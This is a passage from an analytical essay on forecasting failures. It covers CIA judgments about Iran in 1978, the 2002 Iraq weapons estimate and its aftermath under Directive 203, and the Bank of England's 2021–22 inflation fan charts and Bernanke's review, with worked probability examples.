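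For illustration, suppose an analyst reads the reports from the streets and puts the chance of a serious crisis at 50 percent. The analyst is also 90 percent sure that the Shah would crack down in a serious crisis, and certain that he would not do so otherwise. When no crackdown comes, the analyst should lower the chance of a serious crisis to 9 percent. An analyst who also started at 50 percent, but was only 50 percent sure that the Shah would crack down in a serious crisis, should lower it to 33 percent. Both reason correctly from their premises, and their estimates differ only because they assume different things about the Shah.

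The events of 1978 could hardly disprove that assumption. If the Shah tolerated a riot in March, he might still suppress one in April. The evidence against it would be clear only if he held back in a crisis that everybody recognised as serious, and by then his regime might be past saving. Stansfield Turner, the CIA's director, said afterwards that he had believed "well into October" that the Shah could deal with the opposition and would step in before it was too late.

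A second belief, that the opposition would split, had the same defect, because moderate and radical clergy who were currently united might still fall out later. In a draft of 23 August, the agencies saw "virtually no chance" that the opposition could agree on a meaningful programme with popular appeal. The two beliefs also conflicted, since repression would tend to unite the Shah's opponents, and every week he waited for them to divide made repression harder.

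Beliefs of this kind can still be true. Devlin and Jervis argue that the analysts should have held this one less confidently because no timely evidence could count against it, and should have told their readers so. The analysts should also have looked harder at the indirect evidence. They studied whether the Shah *could* use force and correctly judged that the army was loyal, as it remained until very late in the year, but they wrote little about whether he *would* use force. Visitors had found him depressed and uncertain for months, and his generals had to persuade him to impose martial law in September. The United States was also urging him to avoid repression. He believed that nothing important happened in Iran without American involvement, so he might have feared that Washington would abandon him if he ignored its advice.

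The disagreement between the agencies partly explains this neglect. According to Kitchens, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency thought the Shah's power rested on his army and security services, so they watched whether those stayed loyal and whether he kept his self-confidence. The State Department's analysts gave more weight to popular support and the economy. An analyst who focused on the army could find it loyal month after month and see little reason to worry about the crowds.

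### Indicators that would have tested the belief

Devlin and Jervis recommend that analysts make explicit predictions and name indicators, events that should not occur if their view is correct. In December 1977 the embassy had no doubt that the authorities would restore order by force if student protests continued. Officials made similar statements through September 1978, when the protests were far larger, and nobody pointed out that they had heard this forecast before. When the government reacted to the Tabriz riots less harshly than many had feared, the embassy called this "somewhat cheering", but it was also a sign that the Shah might tolerate more disorder than people expected.

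The embassy nearly set a proper test of the second belief. In a cable on 17 August, it suggested that the moderates might be satisfied if the Shah replaced his prime minister and some leading ministers and began a serious campaign against corruption. Within a few weeks he had gone much further, but the moderates still refused to settle, and nobody went back to the cable.

Applied to the beliefs of 1978, the advice would have produced a list such as this one.

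| Belief | Event that should not occur if it is true | When it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| The Shah will use force once protests become serious | Protests far exceed those of December 1977 and no general crackdown follows | By August 1978 |
| Gunfire will deter demonstrators | Protests spread to more cities after police kill people | By April 1978 |
| Concessions will win over the moderate clergy | The Shah exceeds the embassy's suggested terms and they refuse to settle | September 1978 |
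| Martial law will restore control | People widely ignore it and strikes spread | October 1978 |

Writing such a list early keeps the standard of comparison from shifting. Analysts in 1978 measured each demonstration against those of recent weeks, so as unrest grew, so did the amount they considered compatible with the Shah's survival. Devlin and Jervis imagine an analyst who fell into a coma in autumn 1977 and woke the following summer. The change would have astonished him, but colleagues who had read every cable in between had grown used to it.

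Naming a threshold in advance also lets analysts treat the Shah's restraint as evidence that he is not firm. Suppose an analyst is 90 percent sure that he is firm, and writes down a level of protest at which a firm ruler would crack down 80 percent of the time and a hesitant one 10 percent. If protests reach that level and the Shah holds back, the analyst's confidence should fall to 67 percent. If he holds back a second time, and the two cases are independent, it should fall to 31 percent. Without a threshold, the analyst can stay at 90 percent by saying that the protests are not yet serious enough for a firm ruler to crack down.

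This method would not have given a clear answer in 1978. Troops shot demonstrators on 8 September, and about a month of relative peace followed. An analyst with a list could reasonably have ticked off "uses force" and "force works" and grown more confident just as the danger increased. To correct that impression, the analyst would have needed the indicators on concessions and martial law, and the one on martial law came only in October. Devlin and Jervis wanted the predictions mainly as private benchmarks, and they did not think that one failed prediction should have led anyone to conclude that the Shah was about to fall.

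### How much better the forecast could have been

Devlin and Jervis think the CIA could hardly have recognised extreme danger much before some time in September. Only people who had thought the Shah weak from the start could have concluded before late August that he might not survive. In their post-mortem, Devlin and Jervis give these people limited credit, because they suspect that many had wrongly predicted his downfall before, and because a person can be right for the wrong reasons. Devlin and Jervis could not think of another recent case in which unarmed crowds had overthrown an established regime that still had large, united security forces behind it.

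If analysts had recognized the revolution in September, they would still have done so several weeks earlier than they did. On 12 September, the State Department's intelligence bureau asked for a paper on the Shah's short-term prospects. The CIA took a week to agree that the paper should be written, and drafting it took another ten days. By then the streets were calmer, which apparently influenced the paper's conclusion that the immediate danger had passed.

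In their defense, analysts told Devlin and Jervis that they had seen no use in discussing so many months ahead the risks of the free elections planned for June 1979, when policymakers wanted the latest news. Turner conceded a larger failure. In a remark quoted by Ray Takeyh, he said the CIA had not foreseen that a 78-year-old cleric who had spent fifteen years in exile would unite the Shah's opponents in "a truly national revolution".

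A House subcommittee judged in January 1979 that intelligence collection and analysis had been weak, but it also blamed policymakers whose faith in the Shah left them with little interest in his opponents. One analyst told it that "you couldn't give away intelligence on Iran", according to UPI's *House panel spreads blame for spook goof* (1979). Kitchens calls the criticism of the intelligence "not entirely fair", because the agencies had reported the main demonstrations and riots accurately. That is a good defence of their reporting, but it does not answer the complaint that nobody worked out what the events implied. The CIA's own files support the charge against policymakers. CIA's *Meeting with Dr. Brzezinski, 27 October 1978* (1978), a memorandum by Turner, records that eleven weeks before the Shah left Iran, the national security adviser asked for an analysis of who the opposition groups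 were and what each represented.

Jervis returned to the case thirty years later in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010). The book concludes, as it does about the 2002 Iraq estimate, that better analysis would have made the judgments "less certain" without leading to fundamentally different conclusions. That improvement could still be large. In the invented example above, an analyst who was less confident that the Shah would act firmly would have put the chance of a serious crisis at one in three instead of one in eleven. The forecast would still have favoured calm, but it would have given officials a much stronger reason to find out before late October who the Shah's opponents were.

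Jervis doubts that an earlier warning would have saved American policy. Outsiders had little influence over the forces driving the revolution, and the Carter administration was too divided to agree on a response.

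## Iraq, 2002: near-certainty about weapons that did not exist

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies told President George W. Bush and Congress that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Most of the agencies also judged that it was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. American and allied forces invaded in March 2003, and the teams that searched the country afterwards found neither stockpiles nor a nuclear programme.

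The Iraq case differs from the Cuban and Iranian cases because analysts ruled out something that was already true, rather than something that happened later. They wrote that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons," which excluded the possibility that Iraq had destroyed them, as it had done more than a decade earlier.

The agencies wrote the estimate in a hurry. Members of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for it in September 2002, during a debate about military action, according to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the committee's 2004 report. The agencies had never written a National Intelligence Estimate devoted to these weapons, and their last joint survey was in December 2000.

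### The judgments and what the searchers found

The middle column below condenses the estimate's *Key Judgments* (2002). The right-hand column gives the Iraq Survey Group's findings, as summarised in the WMD Commission's *Case Study* (2005). The group had searched for the weapons after the invasion, and Bush had asked the commission to find out how the agencies went wrong.

| Subject | The agencies, October 2002 | The Iraq Survey Group |
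|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Most agencies: Iraq is rebuilding its programme and, if left unchecked, will probably have a weapon this decade | Iraq had not tried to rebuild it after 1991 |
| Biological | Iraq has agents and mobile factories, and most of the programme is larger than before the 1991 Gulf War | Iraq apparently destroyed its stocks in 1991 and 1992; no evidence of mobile factories |
| Chemical | Iraq has resumed production and probably holds 100 to 500 tons | No substantial stockpile and no credible sign of production after 1991 |
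| Missiles | Some exceed the UN's limit of 150 km | The agencies were right |

The agencies admitted in their opening paragraph that they lacked specific information on many key aspects of Iraq's weapons programmes. But they blamed Iraqi concealment for the gaps and concluded that they were seeing only part of the effort, so they treated a lack of evidence as a reason to suspect more. Some of their expressions of doubt also assumed that Iraq had an arsenal and concerned only its size or contents. They wrote that Iraq "probably" had at least 100 tons of chemical agent, and that the chances were even that it was working with smallpox.

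The public saw even less doubt than readers of the classified estimate did. On 4 October, three days after the estimate, the CIA's director published an unclassified paper, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002). It dropped "We judge that" from the estimate's statement about Iraq's programmes, leaving "Iraq has continued". Its opening also omitted the admission about missing information and a note directing readers to the State Department's dissent.

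### Where the dissents stood

The State Department's intelligence bureau, which had also been the more skeptical agency on Iran in 1978, dissented on nuclear weapons. It saw at most a limited effort, found the evidence inadequate for anything more, and would not predict when Iraq might have a bomb. Its dissent appeared at the end of the key judgments, and a bracketed note in the first paragraph referred readers to it. The Energy Department's objection to the main piece of nuclear evidence was one bracketed sentence at the end of a bullet point. Air Force intelligence disagreed, in a separate bullet, that Iraq was building drones mainly to spread chemical or biological agents.

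The State Department's analysts also called reports that Iraq was seeking African uranium "highly dubious". Their objection appeared in an annex on page 84, sixty pages after the agencies had set out the reports. Bush repeated a version of the claim in his State of the Union address in January 2003, attributing it to the British government. When international inspectors received the documents behind the American reports, they immediately recognised them as forgeries, one of which labelled a Friday as a Wednesday.

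The main evidence for a nuclear weapons programme was the aluminium tubes that Iraq had been trying to buy since 2001. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges, the machines that spin uranium gas to concentrate the part a bomb needs. The Energy Department, which employed the government's centrifuge experts, thought they were for rockets. The tubes had the same dimensions and alloy as those in an 81-millimetre rocket that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Centrifuges made with them would have been so inefficient that Iraq would have needed at least 10,000 to make one bomb a year.

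An army centre with expertise in conventional weapons backed the CIA, calling it "highly unlikely" that the tubes were for rockets. Its two main rocket analysts later said they had not known the dimensions of Iraq's own rocket. In early September 2002 a CIA officer proposed obtaining the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The CIA refused because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a cover story.

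The rocket explanation also had gaps. The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq had accepted cruder tubes for the same rockets, and it attributed the demand for finer ones largely to bureaucratic inefficiency and engineers' fear of their superiors. But on balance, the technical evidence before the war favoured the Energy Department's view.

The Department of Energy rejected the claim that the tubes were for centrifuges, but it weakened its dissent by agreeing that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. For that judgment it relied on evidence that the WMD Commission considered flimsy, including reports that Iraq had sought uranium from Africa. A reader who counted agencies therefore saw all but one accept the nuclear judgment, although the agency that knew most about centrifuges had rejected the main evidence for it. No agency recorded a dissent from the statement that Iraq had chemical and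 biological weapons.

### How one man's story became a fact

The judgment on biological weapons relied almost entirely on an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball, whom the National Security Archive (2007) identifies as Rafid Ahmed Alwan. He told German intelligence that Iraq was making germ weapons in mobile factories. The Germans kept the Americans away from him but passed his claims to the Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001. The official wording grew firmer while reasons for doubt accumulated.

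| Period | Official wording | Reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | A single source "suggests" that Iraq has made biological agents; the agencies cannot confirm it | The one American to meet him notes a hangover, and excellent English that his handlers had said he did not speak |
| 2001 | Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents | His handlers call him "out of control" and lose track of him; imagery shows a wall across the route he said the trailers took |
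| September 2002 | "We know" that Iraq has developed mobile production, the CIA's director tells senators | In April a second foreign service had likened some of his behaviour to a fabricator's |
| October 2002 | "Baghdad has mobile facilities" | By a CIA division chief's account, a German official warns around this time that he may be inventing things |
| February 2003 | Secretary of State Colin Powell presents the story to the UN Security Council | A CIA station had reported in January that the Germans could not verify it |

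No one ever checked the source properly. The Defense Intelligence Agency's collectors saw their job as passing reports along, and considered a source validated if the analysts believed him. The analysts believed him because his account was detailed, technically feasible and consistent with what they already thought. They then counted his reports as evidence for those same views.

The wording of the estimate hid how little evidence there was. The agencies called Curveball "credible", apparently meaning that the machines he described could work, but an ordinary reader would think he was reliable. They also cited multiple sources, but the three besides Curveball had supplied only one report each, and one of the three was a known fabricator. The Defense Intelligence Agency had warned about him in May 2002 without recalling his report, and two months later analysts were using it again.

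Analysts did not count contrary evidence against the theory. They suggested that the wall might be a temporary structure put up to fool American satellites. In a memorandum for a senior policymaker, the CIA wrote that UN inspectors' years of fruitless searches for mobile factories "indicate they are well hidden". That reasoning breaks a basic rule of probability. If finding a mobile factory would make the theory more likely, then failing to find one must make it less likely, though perhaps only slightly when the target is easy to hide.

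In December 2002 a CIA operations officer argued heatedly that the agency should not rely on Curveball. An analyst defended him. The deputy director's assistant, who had called the meeting, deferred to the analyst as the "master" of the case and played down the doubts in his summary. The operations officer says the head of the clandestine service then told her that such judgments belonged to the analysts, but he does not recall the conversation. The division chief says he warned the deputy director, John McLaughlin, shortly before Powell's speech. McLaughlin denies this, and nobody told Powell about the doubts.

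A German intelligence officer later said in the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'* that his service had "always told them it was not proven". But the WMD Commission reported that the service officially stood by Curveball and agreed that the Americans could use his information in public. The CIA withdrew his reports in May 2004.

### Inherited assumptions and layered inference

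In its conclusions, which OnTheIssues reproduces, the Senate committee described a "layering" effect, in which analysts built assessments on earlier judgments without carrying forward the uncertainty in them. This can make analysts far too confident even when each step is sound. Suppose an analyst is 80 percent sure that a source is honest, 80 percent sure that an honest source in his position has understood what he saw, and 80 percent sure that a plant he correctly described is still running. The chance that all three hold is 51 percent, but colleagues who treat each step as settled before taking the next will report that the plant is running.

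The three main inquiries gave similar accounts of where the underlying assumption came from. The Senate committee blamed a collective presumption, or "group think", that led analysts to read ambiguous evidence as proof and to play down contrary evidence. The WMD Commission thought it reasonable to suspect Iraq, given its record, but found that analysts had become so convinced that they in effect required evidence that Iraq did *not* have the weapons. In Britain, a review led by Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, reported in July 2004 that assessors had over-reacted to past mistakes, and that worst-case estimates had lost their caveats and become the accepted view.

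American intelligence agencies had underestimated Iraq before. In November 1990 they judged that it was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, but inspectors then discovered a programme far more advanced than any intelligence service had thought. Analysts in 2002 were determined not to be fooled again, and they leaned towards false alarms, as officials also tend to do in studies that score their judgments.

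The inquiries disagreed about whether Iraq had sought uranium from Africa. Butler considered the British government's claim well founded because the government had intelligence from sources other than the forged documents. The CIA had concluded in June 2003 that, without those documents, it no longer had enough evidence to say that Iraq had sought uranium abroad.

### Whether politics shaped the estimate

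The WMD Commission found no evidence of political pressure, and analysts all told it that pressure had never made them change a judgment. According to the Heritage Foundation, the Senate report offers no such evidence either. Butler found no sign that policy had skewed the British assessments in any direction.

The chronology supports their view. Curveball's reports began to raise American assessments of the Iraqi threat in 2000, under President Clinton, and the CIA started arguing in 2001 that Iraq's aluminium tubes were meant for centrifuges. The estimate also contained judgments that were awkward for advocates of war. The agencies wrote that Iraq appeared for now to be holding back from terrorist attacks on the United States, and that it would probably attempt them if it feared an attack that threatened the regime's survival. Jervis, who had examined the CIA's failure in Iran, adds that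 officials pressed hardest for a link between Iraq and al-Qaeda, and that the agencies largely resisted that pressure.

Critics found contrary evidence in the commission's own report. Cirincione (2005), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, pointed to two CIA analysts who lost their positions for "causing waves" after they questioned Curveball's reliability. An Energy Department analyst denied any pressure but told the commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding its programme. The commission also relied heavily on analysts' accounts of their own motives, and analysts may not know or want to admit why they found an argument convincing.

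The commission had no mandate to examine how politicians used the intelligence. When the Senate committee released its final reports in 2008, its chairman, Jay Rockefeller, said that the administration had repeatedly presented intelligence as fact when it was "unsubstantiated, contradicted, or even non-existent". The Federation of American Scientists' *Senate Committee Issues Reports on Pre-War Iraq Intel* includes his statement.

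Pressure explains little about why analysts came to believe in the weapons, since most of them believed before anyone had much reason to press them. It better explains why hardly anyone wanted to reopen the question in the winter of 2002–03, when doubts about Curveball reached senior levels of the CIA. No one needed to give an order, because analysts could see that war was coming and that changing their minds would cause trouble.

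### Why sound reasoning would have led to "probably"

In a 2006 article, *Reports, Politics, and Intelligence Failures*, Jervis objected that the inquiries assumed a wrong answer must come from bad reasoning. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons, hidden his programmes and obstructed inspectors, and his country had endured years of sanctions as a result. The natural explanation was that he had something to protect. In fact he had got rid of the weapons and would not convincingly show it, but that seemed far less plausible.

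On this account, analysts accepted Curveball and the tubes largely because both fitted a story they already found persuasive. Without them, the case would have been weaker, but the story would still have been plausible. A careful analyst in 2002 would have concluded that Iraq *probably* had chemical and biological weapons, and said that this was mostly an inference from its behaviour. No sound method would have led analysts to conclude that Iraq had none.

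The WMD Commission partly agrees. It does not blame the agencies for their hypothesis, and it accepts that doubts would have remained even if they had recruited one of Saddam's few confidants. But it thinks they could have come "much closer" to the truth. The disagreement is largely about how much weight to give missing evidence. Iraq had been a high-priority target for years, yet the agencies had collected very little evidence, which could mean either that Iraq was hiding its weapons very well or that it had none.

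Writing "probably has" instead of "has" would have left analysts able to change their minds. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002. Suppose a round of inspections would miss existing weapons 30 percent of the time. An analyst who began at 80 percent should fall to 55 percent after one round that found nothing, and to 26 percent after a second, independent one. An analyst who began at 99 percent would still be at 90 percent after both rounds. Real inspections were less independent than this, and anyone who thought Iraq was very good at hiding weapons would have moved less. Still, before the invasion the inspectors had concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets and had shown that the uranium documents were forged, yet the CIA continued to believe the tubes were for centrifuges.

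### Directive 203

The current American standards for intelligence analysis stem from the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, which created the post of Director of National Intelligence and required the new office, ODNI, to make someone responsible for the quality and independence of analysis. ODNI issued the standards as Intelligence Community Directive 203 in June 2007 and replaced that text in January 2015 with the version now in force. Many of the current rules correspond to faults in the 2002 estimate.

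Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, including access, validation and motive, and ODNI strongly encourages them to identify the sources that matter most to a judgment. They must separate information from assumptions and explain what would follow if an assumption were wrong. They must also point out significant disagreements between agencies and say how a judgment differs from earlier ones. Explaining such differences would have exposed the change from judging in the 1990s that Iraq "could have" biological weapons to judging in 2002 that it "has" them.

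The judgment about biological weapons shows why the directive's rule that likelihood and confidence go in separate sentences is useful. In 2002 the agencies used "high confidence" for both. Under the directive, an analyst could have written that Iraq was likely to have these weapons, and then, in a second sentence, that confidence in this was low because it depended on one man whom no American had been able to question.

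ODNI also requires "analysis of alternatives". Analysts must assess other plausible explanations, particularly when uncertainty is great or an unlikely event would have serious consequences, and name indicators that would make them more or less likely. In 2002, the obvious alternative was that Iraq had destroyed its weapons and was hiding this or could not prove it. A writer can satisfy the rule by mentioning an alternative only to dismiss it. There is also limited evidence on whether such techniques make judgments more accurate.

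The directive has changed little since 2015. A 2022 amendment gave more independence to the analytic ombuds, who hears complaints of bias or political interference. A 2023 amendment required annual training. The Federation of American Scientists lists no amendment in 2025, but its list also omits the 2022 one.

People have argued much more about how to apply the standards. In 2025 the National Intelligence Council judged that the Venezuelan government did not control Tren de Aragua, a criminal gang, contradicting a claim President Trump had made to justify using the Alien Enemies Act. Axios' *Scoop* (2025), citing the New York Times, reports that the chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, asked for "some rewriting" so that nobody could use the document against her or the president. The conclusion did not change. Within days of the document's release, Gabbard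 dismissed the council's acting chair and his deputy, as Just Security recounts, and an aide accused them of "politicizing intelligence". Intelligence officials told Axios that they feared analysts would start to censor themselves.

Gabbard's office, ODNI, said in a fact sheet on its reorganisation that a draft of the council's long-range report, *Global Trends*, broke the tradecraft standards to promote a political agenda. In February 2026 the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, ordered the agency to retract or substantially edit 19 reports from the previous decade. Trump's appointees to an advisory board had found that the reports fell short of "tradecraft standards" or showed political bias, according to *CIA retracts and revises reports for 'bias' after review by Trump-appointed board*.

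Such a review could be a proper use of the standards, since reports can be biased in any direction, and outsiders cannot judge classified reports they have not seen. But the directive offers limited protection against interference from the top, because the ombuds who hears analysts' suspicions reports to one of the Director of National Intelligence's deputies.

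## Britain, 2021–2022: inflation forecasts with published probabilities

In May 2021 the Bank of England forecast that British inflation would be about 2 percent at the end of 2022, but it was about 10 percent. The Bank published a probability distribution with its forecast, so its odds can be compared with the result. Nobody can say exactly what odds the intelligence analysts who misjudged Cuba, Iran and Iraq had in mind, because they expressed their doubts in words.

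The Bank of England is Britain's central bank, and its nine-member Monetary Policy Committee sets interest rates. The committee aims to keep consumer price inflation at 2 percent a year. Interest rates take time to affect prices, so it has to base its decisions on forecasts. The committee and the Bank's staff produce a new three-year forecast every quarter.

### How the Bank built its fan charts

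The Bank of England began publishing its inflation forecast as a probability distribution in February 1996 (Britton, Fisher and Whitley, *The Inflation Report projections*). It used a fan chart, a graph in which a single line for past inflation spreads out into shaded bands for the future. The bands widen with time because distant quarters are harder to forecast.

The notes to the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report May 2021* (2021) explain how to read its inflation fan charts. If the same economic circumstances occurred 100 times, the committee expected inflation in any given quarter to fall in the dark central band 30 times, in the next pair of bands 30 times, and in the outermost pair 30 times. In the remaining ten cases, it could fall anywhere outside the fan.

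Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, later reviewed the Bank's methods in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024), which describes how the staff and committee constructed each fan. They centred it on the outcome they thought most likely and based its width on the Bank's forecast errors since 2004, giving less weight to those of 2020. Committee members could then widen or narrow the fan if they thought the times unusually uncertain or calm, but they rarely did. More often they made it lopsided, to show that they thought inflation was more likely to be above the central forecast than below it, or the reverse.

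The underlying curve joins two half bell curves at the most likely value. If the committee thinks the risks are balanced, the halves match and the curve is a normal distribution.

### Scoring the forecast of May 2021

The committee expected inflation to reach about 2.5 percent at the end of 2021, mainly because of energy prices, and to return to 2 percent by the last quarter of 2022. It described other cost pressures as "transitory" and the risks to inflation as "broadly balanced". It voted unanimously to keep its main interest rate at 0.1 percent.

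The calculation below first uses the spread from an earlier fan chart, in the Bank of England's *Inflation Report fan charts November 2017* (2017), and then uses wider spreads. In 2017 the Bank put the 10th and 90th percentiles of inflation at 0.7 and 4.1 percent one year ahead, and at 0.3 and 4.1 percent two years ahead. The end of 2022 was six quarters away from May 2021, halfway between those horizons, which suggests a gap of about 3.6 points between the two percentiles. In a normal distribution that gap equals 2.56 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 1.4 points. A range covering 90 percent of outcomes extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the centre, which gives about −0.3 to 4.3 percent.

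British inflation rose to around 10 percent. That is 8 points above the central forecast, or 5.7 standard deviations.

The 2017 spread may be too narrow for 2021, when the Bank said uncertainty about economic growth was still high by historical standards. The table therefore also shows the results if the true spread was 1.5 times or twice as wide.

| Standard deviation | Top of the 90% range | Chance of 10% inflation or more |
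|---|---|---|
| 1.4 points (2017 spread) | 4.3% | About 1 in 180 million |
| 2.1 points | 5.5% | About 1 in 14,000 |
| 2.8 points | 6.6% | About 1 in 470 |

The figure of 1 in 180 million depends on extending the bell curve far beyond the edge of the fan, where the Bank's chart stopped. Nobody at the Bank claimed those odds. *Censored density forecasts* disputes the common assumption that the Bank described the whole distribution. Taken literally, and assuming balanced risks, the forecast left about a 5 percent chance that inflation would be above the top of the fan. The Bank did not say how much of that probability applied to inflation of 5 percent and how much to inflation of 10 percent.

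The gap makes a large difference to the score. If the Bank had put the whole 5 percent on inflation of 10 percent or more, its logarithmic penalty for that event would be 3, compared with 19 on the bell curve. So even this forecast, which is far more explicit than any intelligence estimate, is vague about the extreme outcomes that officials are most likely to rule out.

The fan was also too wide in quiet years. A spread that averages calm and turbulent years will tend to be too wide in the calm ones and too narrow in the turbulent ones. Between 2015 and 2019, by Bernanke's figures, the Bank's typical error a year ahead was 0.64 percentage points, about half the standard deviation in the 2017 fan. From mid-2021 to late 2023 it was 4.60 points, more than three times that standard deviation.

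The Bank's inflation forecasts look better over longer periods. Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK*, find its inflation fan charts "relatively well calibrated", although another statistical method did better for extreme outcomes. An early evaluation, *Chi-squared tests of interval and density forecasts*, found the fan charts well calibrated for the current quarter but less so a year ahead. These findings are compatible with the large misses of 2022, because a forecaster can be right about how often inflation strays by a point or two and badly wrong about how often it strays by eight. The misses of 2021–23 also shouldn't be counted as many separate failures, because one rise in prices can cause errors in a series of overlapping forecasts.

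### How much of the miss came before the war

The Bank had raised its inflation forecast several times before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Its reports show this, as does *The MPC is being forced to accept inflation five times its target* (2022), by the London economics consultancy Cebr.

| Forecast | Latest inflation figure | What the Bank expected |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | 0.7% | A peak of about 2.5% |
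| August 2021 | 2.5% | A peak of 4% |
| November 2021 | 3.1% | About 4.5% through the winter |
| February 2022 | 5.4% | A peak of 7.25% |
| May 2022 | 7.0% | Just over 9% by the summer, then higher |

The forecast had failed before the war began. The 5.4 percent figure is for December 2021, a quarter for which the committee had forecast about 2.5 percent in May. Even with the 2017 spread for a full year ahead, the top of the 90 percent range would have been about 4.7 percent, and this forecast looked only two quarters ahead. (December is a single month, whereas the fan describes whole quarters, so the comparison is slightly unfair to the Bank.)

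The Bank of England's May 2021 forecast for inflation in late 2022 was about 8 points too low, and roughly two-fifths or more of that miss was visible before the invasion. In early February 2022, three weeks before it, the Bank expected inflation to fall from its peak to 5.2 percent a year later. Its forecast for late 2022 must therefore have been at least 5.2 percent, or at least 3.2 points higher than in May 2021. The rest of the miss appeared after the invasion, but the war probably does not account for all of it, because the Bank's forecasts had repeatedly been too low before the war began.

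### Whether anyone could have known

Bernanke concluded that unusually large errors in these years were "probably inevitable". Oil prices rose by about 150 percent between the start of 2021 and June 2022, and British gas prices rose by 520 percent between the start of 2021 and August 2022. Financial markets and outside experts generally did not predict these shocks either.

That defence works well for the central forecast but less well for the spread. The committee could have allowed for a steep rise in energy prices without foreseeing a war, because such a rise can have many causes. It had assumed that commodity prices would follow market expectations for six months and then stay flat. But the Bank based the fan's width on all its past errors, including those caused by surprises in energy prices, which weakens any argument that the fan described only a world in which this assumption held.

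Some economists were more worried. In May 2021 the Bank's departing chief economist, Andy Haldane, warned against letting the "inflation genie" out of the bottle (BNN Bloomberg, 2023). The governor, Andrew Bailey, said the Bank did not think that inflation would persist. Haldane, like McCone with his hunch about Cuba, gave no probability, so nobody can score his warning against the fan chart. Capital Economics' *Six key calls and three risks for the UK in 2022*, which appeared while the Bank's interest rate was still 0.25 percent and so before the war, predicted a peak of 7 percent, higher than most forecasters expected. Inflation peaked about four points higher still, at 11.1 percent in October 2022, which suggests how much the war added.

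The Bank's errors were much like those of other central banks. The table gives Bernanke's figures for the root mean squared error of inflation forecasts a year ahead, which measures the typical size of a miss and gives extra weight to large misses.

| Central bank | 2015–19 | Mid-2021 to late 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of Canada | 0.41 | 3.07 |
| Norges Bank (Norway) | 1.02 | 3.63 |
| Reserve Bank of New Zealand | 0.65 | 4.22 |
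| Bank of England | 0.64 | 4.60 |
| European Central Bank | 0.67 | 4.99 |
| Riksbank (Sweden) | 0.38 | 5.01 |

Private forecasters of British inflation did no better. Their average forecast had an error of 4.67 points over the same period, and their errors had a correlation of 0.97 with the Bank's. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) found that the Bank's inflation forecasts were accurate compared with common benchmarks, despite the recent misses.

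These comparisons largely clear the Bank of being unusually bad at forecasting, but they cannot show that its 90 percent range was reasonable, because they compare only central forecasts. Forecasters who use similar models and watch one another's work can all be overconfident, much as American agencies were about Iraq's weapons, so their agreement is weak evidence that the risk was unknowable.

### What Bernanke found

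The Bank's governing body commissioned the review in July 2023. Bernanke and his helpers did about 60 interviews. He also spent three weeks at the Bank and sat in on the committee's policy meetings. He thought the equipment was the most serious problem. Some key software was out of date, and staff had to move results between models by hand. They were so busy producing each forecast that they had little time to maintain the models or study why earlier forecasts had gone wrong.

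The Bank's main economic model, COMPASS, assumes that people's long-run expectations of inflation stay fixed at 2 percent, so inflation in the model tends to return to target after any shock. The model also has no detailed account of the energy sector. COMPASS alone does not explain the 2021 forecast, because staff had come to rely more on other models and on judgment. But the belief that expectations would stay stable was also common outside the model. Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review of its forecasting* suggests that the Bank probably called the rise in inflation temporary because it trusted too much in stable expectations.

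Bernanke also criticised the way the Bank used judgment. Staff made each forecast by adjusting the previous one, adding new judgments to the old ones. He warned that this could hide faults in the models and make staff slower to recognise that the economy had changed. The Iran analysts had a similar problem when they measured each protest against the last few weeks. Between February 2021 and February 2022 the Bank raised its expected peak four times in a row. If upward and downward revisions were equally likely, this would happen one time in sixteen. The repeated increases were a good reason to re-examine the whole forecast instead of adjusting it again, though they don't prove bias.

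The published forecast was also never quite what the committee believed, so scoring it partly means scoring assumptions that the committee might not have shared. By convention, it assumed that interest rates would follow market expectations and that the government would do only what it had announced. In February 2021 the Bank therefore left out a widely expected extension of the scheme that paid furloughed workers' wages, and forecast unemployment of 7.7 percent for the spring. Three months later, after the government had extended the scheme, the Bank forecast 5.2 percent for the same quarter.

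Bernanke recommended abolishing the fan charts. He argued that they had weak conceptual foundations, gave readers little information that the Bank could not convey more directly, and attracted little public attention. He proposed replacing them with a written discussion of risks, a published record of past errors, and scenarios, which are forecasts under stated alternative assumptions, such as energy prices 20 percent higher than expected.

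The Bank of England (2024) welcomed the review on the day it appeared, 12 April 2024. MNI's *Bernanke review tells BOE to shift to scenario analysis* reported that the Bank would accept all twelve recommendations, introduce the main reforms in stages, and review its progress at the end of the year. Bernanke had advised the Bank to repair its software and models first and to change its public communications cautiously.

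### Scenarios without probabilities

A scenario links a cause to a result and a response, so a committee can decide beforehand what it would do. A wide fan chart shows that inflation might reach 6 percent, but not why it would or what interest rate would then be appropriate. Staff can also use scenarios to study past mistakes. If they rerun the May 2021 forecast with the energy prices that actually followed, the remaining error must come from the models, the judgments or other assumptions. That would separate the effect of energy prices from other sources of error far better than the rough calculation above.

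There is little sign that scenarios prevented errors elsewhere. Continuum Economics' *BoE Forecast Report* points out that the Federal Reserve and the Riksbank already used scenarios and made similar mistakes. Scenarios are meant to prepare policymakers more than to improve the central forecast, so a fairer test is how quickly those banks reacted. Both began raising interest rates later than the Bank of England. This is only modest evidence because their economies faced different shocks, but it does not support the idea that scenarios made them quicker to act.

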